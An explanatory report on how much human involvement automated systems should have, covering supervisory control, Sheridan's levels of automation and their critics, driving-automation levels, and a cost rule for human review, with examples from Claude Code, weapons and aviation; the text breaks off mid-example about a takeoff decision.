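# How Much Human Involvement Automated Systems Should Have, and How AI Autonomy Changes the Question

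## Supervisory control and what it assumes

Automation is the use of a machine to do something that a person did or could do, such as holding an aircraft on course or regulating a chemical process. A person usually still chooses the goal, checks the result or stands ready to stop the machine, and researchers have disagreed for decades about how much of this people should do. The degree of human involvement in a task is how much of the sensing, judging, deciding, acting and correcting people do. The most common arrangement is supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for a machine, watches it and intervenes now and then, while the machine handles the continuous control. That person is the supervisor, whom much of the older literature calls the operator.

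Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is a current example of the disagreement. It is an AI agent, a system that turns a goal into a plan and carries it out with software tools. A user can approve each action before it happens, or switch on automatic approval and watch. Anthropic examined millions of interactions and found that experienced users tend to move to automatic approval and that the longest sessions ran past forty minutes, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in roughly 9% of turns compared with roughly 5% for new users, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*.

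The experienced user is therefore less involved than the beginner if we count approvals, but more involved if we count interruptions. Anthropic's researchers use the finding to argue against rules that would require a person to approve every action. However, Anthropic sells the tool, and such rules would slow it down. The interruption rate also doesn't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. *Approval is not oversight*, a blog post from the software vendor Unless, goes further and dismisses per-action approval as a queue that people learn to clear. It proposes that somebody set boundaries beforehand and the system enforce them. According to the post, Anthropic is now making automatic mode the default.

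Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, describe the general difficulty behind such disputes. They find that researchers struggle to define the degree of human involvement across different types of automated system, and even for one system when its context changes. They argue that AI adds to the difficulty because it makes automation more complex and can add capacities that belong to autonomy, a system's scope to select its own actions without human direction. These capacities are self-governance (choosing subgoals and plans as well as carrying out given ones), learning (changing behaviour as a result of data or experience) and adaptability (being able to change what it does when the situation changes). A system built on a large language model can take on far more tasks than older automation, but it relies on people to prompt it and check its output, so automation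 and dependence on people grow together. Tsamados and colleagues conclude that the field must reconsider its assumptions about the supervisor, and they favour teaming, in which people and machines reallocate roles as they work. Their findings come from a review of the literature, with examples mainly from defence, and not from an experiment.

The first half of that diagnosis predates today's AI. In *Automation*, Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a founder of the theory of supervisory control, listed the supervisor's functions and then immediately conceded that the proper human role in each context was still difficult to understand. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, a chapter on robots for space, he likewise held that nobody can settle in general what a person should control by hand and what a computer should execute. Designers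 would probably have to decide this separately for each context.

### From remote arms to supervised machines

Supervisory control began as a way to handle signal delay. In the 1940s engineers developed mechanical arms for handling radioactive material behind a protective wall. The operator moved a "master" arm, a "slave" arm on the far side copied the movement, and the operator felt the resistance it met. This works well as long as signals return immediately. In IEEE Spectrum (1967), William Ferrell and Sheridan considered arms much farther away. A signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the moon and back, and at least 188 seconds to Mars and back.

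Operators who face such a delay tend to make one move blind, wait for the picture to catch up, and then make the next. If a job takes *n* moves and the round trip takes *d* seconds, the operator spends about *n* × *d* seconds waiting. Fifty moves would mean 130 seconds of waiting on the moon and more than two and a half hours on Mars. Distance fixes *d*, so Ferrell and Sheridan tried to reduce *n*. A remote device with some autonomy could complete a larger piece of the job on each command, so the operator would no longer have to send each elementary movement separately.

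Ferrell and Sheridan's design for supervisory control has two levels, each a control loop in which a controller repeatedly senses the state of things, compares it with a goal and acts. The computer at the remote site runs the inner loop, reading the sensors, driving the arm and making simple, routine decisions. The person runs the outer loop, setting a sequence of subgoals from time to time, adjusting the machine's settings and, if necessary, guiding the arm directly. Ferrell and Sheridan added a further loop on the operator's side, in which a local computer simulates the remote arm so that the operator can predict its behaviour without waiting for the signal. They also considered a robot that copes with all contingencies by itself. Their own approach required some machine intelligence too, but emphasised "mutual cooperation with the operator".

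The practical limit was the size of the subgoal the machine could manage. The number of possible action sequences grows very large for complex behaviour, and Ferrell and Sheridan expected that the operator would always have to supply subgoals close enough to the present situation for the machine to find a way to reach them.

An experiment described in the same IEEE Spectrum article gave an early sign that automating part of a task affects how people do the rest. S. G. McCandlish simulated a manipulator whose operators saw only intermittent, delayed feedback. They had to move a block from one hole to another with as few commands as possible. After many hours of practice, they could use automatic routines for parts of the job, such as centring the block over the hole. The routines eventually reduced the number of commands, but not at first. Operators also did worse on the part they still had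 to do by hand, because they used the routines to make the task easier rather than to improve their score. When a routine contained bugs, they kept calling up the display to reassure themselves that the system was still working.

Operators of undersea vehicles faced the same problem on Earth. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of these vehicles and treated the operator's work as dependent on how far the system was automated. Their ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a machine doing everything, became the best-known scale in the field. An underwater vehicle without a cable must communicate by sound, and Brooks and Sheridan (1979), in *Superman*, estimated that every 1,600 metres of depth adds a second's delay in each direction. They cited experiments on space manipulation in which delay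 made tasks take at least four times as long.

Brooks and Sheridan built a laboratory system, SUPERMAN, and tested it on jobs such as fetching tools, removing nuts, operating valves and digging. Even with no delay and good visibility, supervisory control improved performance compared with every manual method except a master-slave arm that let the operator feel the forces. Its benefits therefore extended beyond the problem that had prompted it.

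### The supervisor's five roles

The word "supervisor" draws an analogy with people at work. According to Brooks and Sheridan, a human supervisor plans what subordinates will do, teaches them how, monitors them, corrects them and trusts them to act as directed. Sheridan's later list, which Tsamados and colleagues reproduce, has five roles: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Elsewhere, Sheridan counts six by separating diagnosing a problem from the intervention that follows.

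One of SUPERMAN's demonstration tasks, taking a nut off a bolt and dropping it in a box, passes through all five.

*Planning* happens before the arm moves. The supervisor splits the job in two because the box always sits in the same place relative to the vehicle, while the nut's position is unknown until the vehicle finds it. The routine for the box can therefore store fixed positions, but the one for the nut has to store movements relative to wherever the hand starts.

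*Teaching* means giving the computer the plan. The supervisor guides the arm through the movements, presses a button to record each position, and enters the commands to run between them: grip the nut, give it half a turn, pull back slightly, test the force. If the pull meets more than a set resistance, the nut is still on the thread and the routine repeats. Otherwise, the nut is free and the arm carries it to the box.

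Once the routine starts, the supervisor is *monitoring*. The computer now closes the inner loop by itself, using its force sensor to decide whether to turn the nut again. The supervisor watches the video and the computer's display for signs that the work isn't going to plan, such as the hand slipping off the nut.

The supervisor can *intervene* by pressing the stop button or pulling on the master arm. The slave arm moves under computer control while the master arm stands still, so the two no longer match when the supervisor takes over. SUPERMAN has a separate state for removing this mismatch before manual control resumes. Sheridan's definition of intervening also covers the routine case in which the machine reaches its goal and the supervisor takes control back to set the next one.

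*Learning* comes last. Suppose the supervisor set the force threshold too low, so drag on the arm registered as resistance and the routine kept turning a nut that was already loose. The supervisor raises the threshold, saves the corrected routine and uses it on the next bolt.

In this example the person learns and the machine receives an edited program. But the early designers also allowed for machines that change. Brooks and Sheridan distinguished fixed strategies from adaptive and learning ones. They counted a machine as adaptive if it recorded where it last found a tool, and so kept up with a rack that shifts, even though designers had determined in advance how it would adapt. Their example of learning was a system that watches the operator perform a task until its confidence is high enough for it to take over gradually. In supervisory systems, they expected the human operator to supply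 any detailed model of the world. The contrast that Tsamados and colleagues draw with AI is therefore one of degree, because the theory already included learning and adaptation but left most of the planning and nearly all of the understanding to the person.

### In, on and out of the loop

A shorter set of terms, common in debates over autonomous weapons, classifies systems by a person's role while the system runs. With a person *in the loop*, the system needs that person's approval for each action. With a person *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while that person watches and can override it. A person *out of the loop* has no part while the system runs. A new user of Claude Code who approves every command is in the loop, and an experienced user who watches and interrupts is on the loop. Someone who leaves the agent to run overnight and reads the result in the morning is out of the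 loop until then.

Machine-learning researchers usually use "human in the loop" to mean that people supply feedback or labels, which developers use to improve a model. This happens while the system is being developed, whereas supervisory control happens while it operates. A model trained on many thousands of human ratings may still act without anyone approving its actions. Tsamados and colleagues note another use in the safety guidance for ChatGPT, where the phrase means that a person reviews the model's outputs, especially in high-stakes domains. They rightly complain that such borrowing fragments the discussion, since two people can agree that a system needs a human in the loop while having different people, tasks and moments in mind.

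Even in the operational sense, the three labels leave much open, because nobody has yet fully described what each requires in practice. The Patriot, an American air defence missile system, shows what they omit. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper, lists it among weapons that have for decades been able to select and engage targets on their own under defined conditions. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. The think tank CNAS (2017) attributes both incidents to a complex mix of human and machine failures. After an investigation, the US Army admitted that training standards were missing, that procedures for autonomous operation were unclear and that operators commonly lost track of what was in the air. The label reflects none of these faults, because a crew with a working override counts as on the loop whether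 or not it has been trained to judge when to use it.

Analysts also disagree about where to look for the remedy. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, another air defence system, as a case study in organisational policy and procedure. ARI looks to the design stage, because it argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon enters service. If ARI is right, better training would do little, because the crew could still see and do only what the designers had allowed.

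### Six assumptions

Supervisory control works only if certain things are true of the task, the machine and the person. The literature does not list these conditions in one place, so this report reconstructs the six below by asking what each of the supervisor's roles requires. It draws partly on the designs of Sheridan and his co-authors and partly on the weaknesses that Tsamados and colleagues identify. Planning and teaching require a task that people can divide. Monitoring requires machine behaviour that a person can recognise as normal and a display that reveals it. Intervening requires time, a machine that follows commands and a person who can do the work. Learning requires the machine to behave consistently enough for past lessons to still apply, which adds to the predictability that monitoring already requires.

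People can divide a task between human and machine before the work begins. In *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan gave the operator the high-level functions tied to the unpredictable parts of the task and gave the machine the well-defined ones.

Supervisory control assumes that the system is predictable enough for the supervisor to know what normal behaviour looks like and recognise a departure from it. A supervisor who expects the arm to grip, turn and pull will notice when it turns without pulling.

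Supervisory control assumes that a display can present the machine's state in a form a person can follow. Ferrell and Sheridan thought that "OK" might be a sufficient report after a successful manoeuvre, but that a fault in a complex system might require a lot of communication.

Supervisory control assumes that the supervisor has enough time between the first sign of trouble and the harm to notice, decide and act. When the machine is far away, that time must also cover the signal delay in both directions.

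Supervisory control assumes compliance, meaning that the machine does what the supervisor tells it to do, including stopping. Every form of intervention depends on this, from correcting a subgoal to pressing the stop button.

Supervisory control assumes that the supervisor keeps the capacity to take over, with enough skill and understanding of the situation to do the work or stop it safely. Tsamados and colleagues find this expectation in what they call performance control, where a person is supposed to correct or replace a malfunctioning system.

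## Whether human involvement can be measured on one scale

A supervisor needs to know how much of a task the machine has taken over, and engineers have long wanted to express this as a number. Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels provide one, but two wordings of them are in use. The second comes from *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), which Sheridan wrote with the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens. The table paraphrases both.

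| Level | 1978 wording | 2000 wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out | The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | The computer offers a full set of options |
| 3 | The computer helps work out the options and suggests one, which the person may ignore | The computer narrows the options to a few |
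| 4 | The computer chooses an action, which the person may or may not carry out | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer chooses an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto the action |
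| 7 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person what it did | The computer acts and then always tells the person |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only on request | The computer acts and tells the person only on request |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides what to tell the person | The computer acts and tells the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell the person | The computer decides everything and ignores the person |

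The rewording changed what some of the levels mean. At level 6 in the 1978 version, the person hears about the action in plenty of time to stop it. In the 2000 version, the time is limited and could be two seconds. Supervisory control assumes that the supervisor has time to notice, decide and act, so level 6 meets that condition by definition in the 1978 version but may not in the 2000 version. Level 1 also changed. Sheridan and Verplank were writing about remote-controlled vehicles and assumed that a computer would carry out the job, whereas the 2000 version starts with a person who has no help at all. Calling a system "level 6" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer says which list they mean.

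The scale also measures different things at different levels. Levels 2 to 4 concern who produces the options. Levels 5 and 6 concern permission, and they match the labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" fairly well. Levels 7 to 9 concern only what the person finds out, since the computer does the whole job every time. Hearing less about a finished job doesn't seem to be a further amount of the same thing as losing the power to approve it. Real systems can also fall between levels. A Claude Code user who approves each command is at level 5. One who watches in automatic mode sees each action as it happens, which is later than at level 6 but earlier than at level 7.

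Even so, the list is still used. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) present a ten-level model when they explain what automation is, and researchers have developed similar scales for AI agents.

### Four functions, each with its own level

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had already abandoned a single scale in the 2000 article. The ten levels mostly describe how a system chooses and carries out an action, and leave out how it gets its information. So they divided a task into four functions. In air traffic control, *acquiring information* could mean tracking aircraft by radar, and *analysing* it could mean predicting that two of them will pass too close. *Deciding* means choosing which aircraft should turn, and *acting* means sending the instruction. A designer can automate each function to a different level, so a system has a profile of four levels.

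Profiles describe systems better than single levels do, but they are harder to compare. Two imaginary hospital systems illustrate this. System A collects and interprets a patient's readings with little human help, then lists possible treatments. A doctor picks one and gives it. System B is a drug pump. A nurse takes most of the readings and interprets them. The pump then chooses a dose and delivers it unless it is vetoed within a short time.

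| | Acquiring | Analysing | Deciding | Acting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 4.75 |
| System B | 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 4.75 |

A and B have the same average, but a doctor would have a different job with each, deciding and acting with A and gathering and interpreting information with B.

Equal averages don't show that A and B are equally automated, because the levels give an order but no distances. Level 8 is above level 4, but nothing in the model makes it twice as much automation. Any relabelling that keeps the order is therefore as good as the original. If we square every level, A averages 33.25 and B averages 25.75, so A ranks as more automated. If we take square roots instead, A averages about 2.02 and B about 2.14, so B ranks higher.

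Giving some functions more weight than others doesn't remove the problem. A scores five levels higher than B on each of the first two functions, four lower on deciding and six lower on acting. With equal weights, these differences cancel out. Somebody who cares most about who gives the drug will weight acting heavily and find B more automated, while somebody who worries about misread symptoms will find A more automated. The weights reflect what the person comparing them cares about and can't be derived from the profiles.

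Some systems can be ranked without weighting the four functions. If one system scores at least as high as another on all four, and higher on at least one, it is more automated. For example, a system C with levels 8, 8, 6 and 7 is more automated than both A and B. Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial order because it leaves some pairs unranked.

If two systems can be ranked only when one scores at least as high as the other on all four functions, most pairs of random profiles can't be ranked. Suppose we draw two profiles at random, with all ten levels equally likely for each function. The first profile scores no higher than the second on a given function with probability 0.55, and on all four with probability 0.55⁴, or about 9%. Counting both directions, about 18% of pairs can be ranked and 82% can't. The share among real systems is probably lower than 82%, because they aren't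 random draws and a designer who automates decisions has usually automated some of the sensing too. But it won't be small, and for those pairs we can't say which system involves people more without specifying a function.

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) divides a weapon into four functions: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. Precision-guided munitions have autonomous mobility and triggering, and sometimes navigation, but a person chooses the target. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun finds targets autonomously with motion detectors, but its other three functions aren't autonomous. Each weapon is autonomous in a function where the other isn't, so neither ranks above the other on a single scale. Simply counting autonomous functions can also mislead, since a stationary gun scores low on navigation even though nobody has to navigate it. Firlej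 and Taeihagh conclude that regulators should stop arguing over what "autonomy" means and look for where the human role is changing.

Even within one function, a level can combine two different properties of a machine. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) separates self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to look after itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA let them do. Because failure would have been very expensive, a sizeable team of engineers managed them in detail. The rovers' self-sufficiency was fairly high and their self-directedness low, a combination that Bradshaw and colleagues call under-reliance. They call the opposite combination, a machine with more freedom than ability, over-trust. Autonomy as defined earlier corresponds to self-directedness.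 If a level rises both when engineers improve the machine and when managers relax the rules, a higher level doesn't show which of the two has happened.

### Why a single scale works better for cars

The most widely used scale today covers only driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes it as J3016, and the US road safety regulator has adopted its six levels. Each level specifies how driving is divided between the human and the system.

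| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over if the system fails | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Person | Person | Person | Does not apply |
| 1: driver assistance | System does one of the two | Person | Person | Limited conditions |
| 2: partial | System | Person | Person | Limited conditions |
| 3: conditional | System | System | Person, on request | Limited conditions |
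| 4: high | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5: full | System | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

As you read down the table, the system takes over the controls first, then watching the road, then handling emergencies, and finally driving on the remaining roads. Each level is a profile like the hospital ones, but the standard allows only six combinations and ranks them. It has no level for a car that watches the road while a person steers, though engineers could build such a car. A single scale works here because its writers agreed on the order in which functions pass from person to system. No such agreement exists across aircraft, drug pumps and programming assistants.

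Even so, the numbers don't track the driver's involvement evenly. Moving from level 2 to level 3 relieves the person of watching the road, which is a large change, but moving from 4 to 5 changes only where the car can go. A passenger crossing a city that a level 4 car already covers would notice no difference. According to Jamieson and Skraaning in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, the 2016 edition also leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both intervene in the speed or steering that the levels are about. A car could therefore brake by itself to avoid a crash and still be at level 0.

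Drivers need to know what to do now, which is simpler than a level of automation. *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types*, a paper from MIT's AgeLab, cites evidence that consumers are often confused about what their vehicle's automation can do, and proposes two words for the public, "driving" and "riding". These suit drivers better than J3016's six levels, although level 3 fits neither word, because the occupant is riding until the car signals them to take over. Engineers still need the finer distinctions, so J3016 was never likely to serve both groups.

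### The objections to levels

Bradshaw and colleagues go beyond splitting autonomy in two. They argue that a scale of levels rests on what earlier researchers called the substitution myth, the idea that a machine can take over a function while everything else about the work stays the same. They reason that functions depend on one another, so when designers automate a subtask, people have to keep track of the machine, give it what it needs and pick up the work where the machine stops. This fits the block-moving experiment of the 1960s, in which McCandlish's operators did the manual part of the job worse once they had automatic routines for another part.

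Matthew Johnson, Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich (2018) developed the same thought in *Tomorrow's Human–Machine Design Tools*. Their alternative, coactive design, begins with how the parties rely on each other. The designer breaks the task into small steps and asks who could do each one alone, who could do it but not reliably, and who could only help. The designer then asks what each party must be able to see, predict or direct for that help to work. The drug pump can deliver a dose but can't detect that somebody has attached the wrong bag. A nurse can notice the mistake if the pump displays which drug it has on record. That display could prevent a death, but the pump scores 7 for acting whether or not it has one.

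This shows that levels leave out something important, but not that they are false, since a designer could assign a level and also analyse the dependence. The critics also claim that people who use levels tend not to analyse the dependence. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues argue in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that a whole family of approaches, including supervisory control, relies on levels of autonomy to judge machines and divide up tasks. That goes too far for supervisory control, which Ferrell and Sheridan described in 1967 as two nested loops, eleven years before the ten levels appeared.

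The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar verdict from experience with military programmes. Several organisations had urged its 2012 task force on autonomy to use levels of autonomy as a guide to new designs. In a report that Bradshaw and colleagues quote at length, the task force's members unanimously judged the definitions of these levels irrelevant to the real problems and advised the Department of Defense to stop debating them. Their main reason was that a vehicle doesn't operate at one level, because a mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and each may divide the work differently between person and computer. They also complained that planners treated the levels as steps of increasing difficulty and built development plans around climbing them.

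That complaint is about misuse, and the task force wrote that people often interpret the ten levels incorrectly. Sheridan has made the same point about his own scale. According to Tsamados and colleagues, he called it a rudimentary, qualitative idea and meant it as a way to think about machine behaviour and human roles, not as a guideline. They add that nobody has provided proper guidance on how to apply the levels in different contexts.

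Several airlines began with rigid definitions of automation levels for their pilots, according to a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration cited by Jamieson and Skraaning. With experience, the airlines concluded that the linear hierarchy behind these definitions didn't exist. A pilot can select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight director (which displays guidance for the pilot to follow) independently. As with the hospital pair, the resulting combinations have no single ranking. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suits the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning also report that when a speaker at a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling asked whether anyone present found levels of automation useful, nobody said yes. This is only an anecdote, but designers were the people that levels were meant to help.

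### Whether levels predict anything

A crude scale can still be useful if it predicts something. Doctors use pain scores that have no natural unit because the scores help them choose a treatment. If higher levels of automation reliably went with lower workload, for example, designers could use the levels without settling the philosophical question of whether human involvement is a single quantity.

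In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments and found such regularities. Jamieson and Skraaning object that most participants were students doing laboratory tasks, and that only four of the studies tested anyone else. They looked at those four separately and added their own experiment, with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator. For each study they give a rank correlation between the degree of automation and an outcome. The correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the outcome showed no trend as automation increased.

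For air traffic controllers, the correlation was 0 on all six outcomes, which included performance, workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next). For routine performance, the correlation was 1 among airline pilots in a full-scale simulator and −0.82 among military personnel working outside their expertise. In the nuclear experiment, performance and workload showed no trend, but situation awareness rose with automation. Jamieson and Skraaning find little evidence in these results that levels of automation predict outcomes in complex work, though they accept that levels may do so for simple tasks.

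The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because the method ranks two conditions differently only when the difference between them is statistically significant. A small study can therefore produce a 0 even if a real effect exists. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves have doubts about the ranking method. Five studies can't establish that levels never work for experts, but they do show that findings from student experiments don't automatically apply to a control room, where mistakes have far more serious consequences.

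### The defence of levels

Jamieson and Skraaning were replying to David Kaber, an engineer who developed a widely used set of levels of automation with Mica Endsley. Kaber's article opened a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* on models of how people and automation interact. According to EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Kaber himself listed several criticisms of levels, including that they don't identify who is responsible for the outcome and don't address the right design question. He still wanted to keep them because, by Jamieson and Skraaning's account, he thought that they are handy, that researchers have nothing better to offer designers, and that more detailed versions might predict more.

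Kaber proposed attaching expected human responses to each level. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), he explains that he used the SAE levels as his example, spelling out what each division of work would mean for the driver's performance, workload and situation awareness, both normally and when something goes wrong. This would fill a gap, since he notes that the SAE levels don't address safety. But it needs large amounts of data on human performance, and Jamieson and Skraaning don't expect the field to find the resources to collect them. They also reject the argument that a poor tool should stay until a better one arrives. They are right on that narrow point. If a level misleads the designer of a reactor control room, the lack of another scale is no reason to rely on it.

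Endsley, who developed the standard account of situation awareness, defended the use of levels. By Kaber's summary, she argued in her article that levels are useful but that the field needs a broader model in which level is one variable among several. Her slides in *Situation awareness and the future of automation* list level alongside the choices of which function to automate and when. This answers much of the criticism, because a designer who uses Endsley's model doesn't claim that one level describes a whole system, and can assign a pump one level for decisions and another for sensing. The interdependence objection remains, because two designs with the same level, function and timing may still differ in whether the nurse can see which drug the pump has on record.

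*Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (Wickens, 2017) makes a bolder defence, arguing that both simplifying and elaborating Wickens's model of "degree of automation" can meet some of Kaber's concerns. The degree rises when a system reaches a higher level within a function or automates later functions, such as deciding and acting. The model is in effect an attempt to recover one scale from the four-function profile, and it predicts a trade-off between routine performance and performance when the automation fails.

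The rule makes some sense, because a machine that acts on the world leaves a person less room to catch an error than a machine that only displays information. It would probably rank the pump as the more automated of the hospital pair. But A's advantage in the first two functions also matters, and the rule provides no way to work out how many levels of sensing equal one level of acting. According to Kaber, Wickens also accepts that the model needs more detail to explain sudden jumps in how people respond as automation increases. If responses jump, a smooth scale will be most misleading at the points where a designer needs it.

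Sheridan also commented on Kaber's article, and his view of the scale has never depended on whether it predicts anything. If the scale is only a way to think about automation, experiments that find no trend don't refute it. But in that case it also doesn't support a manager's target of "level 8 by next year" or a regulator's requirement of "at least level 5".

Other contributors to the special issue were less attached to levels. Kaber reports that Missy Cummings saw no use for them in design beyond classifying systems, and that Neelam Naikar objected that a level describes who does each task but not who could do it. This matters for supervision because two nurses may use identical pumps even though one can dose patients by hand and the other has never done it. Kaber was a party to the dispute, so his one-line summaries may not match how the others would put their views. Still, the scale's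 inventor treats it as an aid to thought, and Endsley treats it as one variable among several, so it can't establish how much human involvement a system has.

### Control and automation as separate dimensions

The ten levels run from a person doing everything to a machine doing everything, so more automation always means less human control. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that human control and automation are instead two independent dimensions. A piano has high human control and little automation, and an airbag has the reverse. He argues that designers should often aim for high levels of both, a combination that the one-dimensional scale rules out.

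His examples of devices in that corner include a digital camera, which focuses, measures the light and steadies the picture while the photographer chooses the subject, the framing and the moment. A defender of the four-function model could reply that this is merely a profile, with the person in charge of some functions and the camera of others. If the photographer sets the exposure by hand, automation of that function falls as human control rises, as it would on the old scale.

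That reply doesn't cover every case. Most cameras let the photographer ask for a picture slightly brighter than the automatic setting. The camera still measures the light and works out the exposure, but it aims for the brightness the photographer chose. Both contribute to the same function, and neither contribution reduces the other. Ferrell and Sheridan designed the same arrangement for remotely operated arms, with a person setting goals for an inner loop that the machine runs. So Shneiderman is right that human control and automation can rise together, provided that the person can adjust the goal. The photographer can also preview the picture and retake it, which makes control easy to keep, whereas a surgeon using a robot can't redo a cut.

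An airbag inflates within a few hundredths of a second of a crash, whereas a person needs about a fifth of a second to react even to a simple signal, so no display or training would let the driver approve it. Shneiderman accepts this and classes airbags as high in automation and low in human control. The case therefore doesn't refute him, but it raises the question of what he counts as control. Engineers set the force at which the airbag inflates, and in some cars a parent can switch off the passenger's airbag before fitting a child seat. People have a good deal of control over airbags if those choices count, but none if only choices made during the crash do.

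Unlike an airbag, which fires once, a trading program might send an order every millisecond. If its supervisor needs two seconds to notice a fault and press stop, about 2,000 orders go out in that time. For any single order, automation and human control aren't independent, because the speed that makes the automation valuable also removes the person's chance to intervene. The supervisor can still cap the size of each order and the total loss, and can shut the program down for the rest of the day. The 2,000 orders may do little harm under a tight cap, but with no cap the supervisor may press stop too late to matter, despite watching just as closely and having the same power to press it.

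## Why the same system needs different involvement in different circumstances

On an airliner, a sensible division of work between pilots and automation can quickly go out of date, yet supervisory control assumes that people can divide the work beforehand. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, considers two functions: steering the aircraft horizontally, and managing its climb and descent. Pilots usually perform both during takeoff. They may then leave the climb to the automation while they steer, hand over both functions while cruising, and take one back before landing. A designer who had to assign each function permanently to either the pilots or the automation would have four options, and Inagaki finds none of them practical.

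Designers have often assigned tasks by comparing the abilities of people and machines. A well-known list from 1951, edited by Paul Fitts, credited people with improvisation and judgement, and machines with fast, repetitive work. Inagaki points out that even if such a list is right on average, people tire after long hours and struggle under time pressure. A person who outperforms the machine at the start of a shift may do worse than it by the end. So designers can divide the work beforehand only if they also decide when the division should change and who may change it.

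Four things can change while the system stays the same. The *environment* changes when ice forms on a wing or fog covers a road. The *stakes* change when an AI agent switches from editing a test copy of a payments database to editing the live one. The *time available* shrinks as an aircraft gathers speed along a runway. The *supervisor's state* changes as they get tired, distracted or out of practice.

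These changes often happen together. Inagaki describes pilots who have set up an automatic landing when the controller tells them that strong winds require the opposite runway. That runway has no equipment for automatic landings, and the approach to it crosses mountains. The pilots must now fly by hand under time pressure, so they have more work when a designer would have wanted to give them less.

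### When a review is worth its cost

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) offers a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It depends on how often each would miss a failure or raise a false alarm, how common failures are, and the consequences of right and wrong decisions. The same reasoning gives a simpler rule for deciding whether a person should review a machine's output.

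Let *p* be the chance that the output is wrong, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches the error, *C* the cost of an uncaught error and *r* the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected loss is *p* × *C*. With one, it is *r* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *C*, because some errors still get through. Review lowers the expected loss when

*p* × *d* × *C* > *r*.

The figures below are illustrative, and each review costs $5.

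| Case | *p* | *d* | *C* | *p* × *d* × *C* | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 1% | 0.6 | $1,000 | $6.00 | Yes |
| Easier conditions, fewer errors | 0.2% | 0.6 | $1,000 | $1.20 | No |
| High stakes, seconds to look | 1% | 0.05 | $100,000 | $50.00 | Yes |

In the rule, the environment mostly affects *p*, the stakes affect *C*, and the time available affects *d*. The state of the person affects both *d*, because a tired reviewer misses more, and *r*, because a busy reviewer has to neglect something else.

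In the third case, review saves ten times what it costs, yet the reviewer misses 95% of the errors, which leaves an expected loss of $950 per output. Someone who knows only that review is worthwhile could easily believe it makes the system safe. Giving the reviewer enough time to raise *d* from 0.05 to 0.6 would save another $550 per output, so a slower process would be worth a good deal here.

Reviewers can also do harm by overriding an output that was correct. If they do this to a fraction *f* of correct outputs, at a cost of *K* each time, the rule becomes

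*p* × *d* × *C* > *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *K*.

Suppose that in the ordinary case the reviewer wrongly overrides 2% of correct outputs and each such mistake costs $100. That adds an average of $1.98 to the cost of each review, bringing it to $6.98, so review now costs more than its $6 benefit. Because 99% of outputs are correct, even a low rate of wrong overrides can outweigh the benefit of catching errors.

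The rule leaves out several things. Nobody knows *p* for conditions the machine has never operated in, where review may matter most. The reviewer's employer may pay *r* while a patient or customer bears *C*. Catching an error can also be worth more than the rule assumes if it reveals a fault that would have spoiled the next thousand outputs. Averaging makes a rare disaster equivalent to many small losses. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value, and a hospital might reasonably prefer one that limits the worst outcome.

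### A decision that changes hands within seconds

Inagaki applied expected loss to a case in which the right division between pilot and automation changes during a single takeoff. An engine alarm sounds while the aircraft is accelerating along the runway. Under the standard rule, the pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1, and otherwise take off and then make an emergency landing. The pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alarm, judge whether it is genuine, decide, and begin to brake if necessary.

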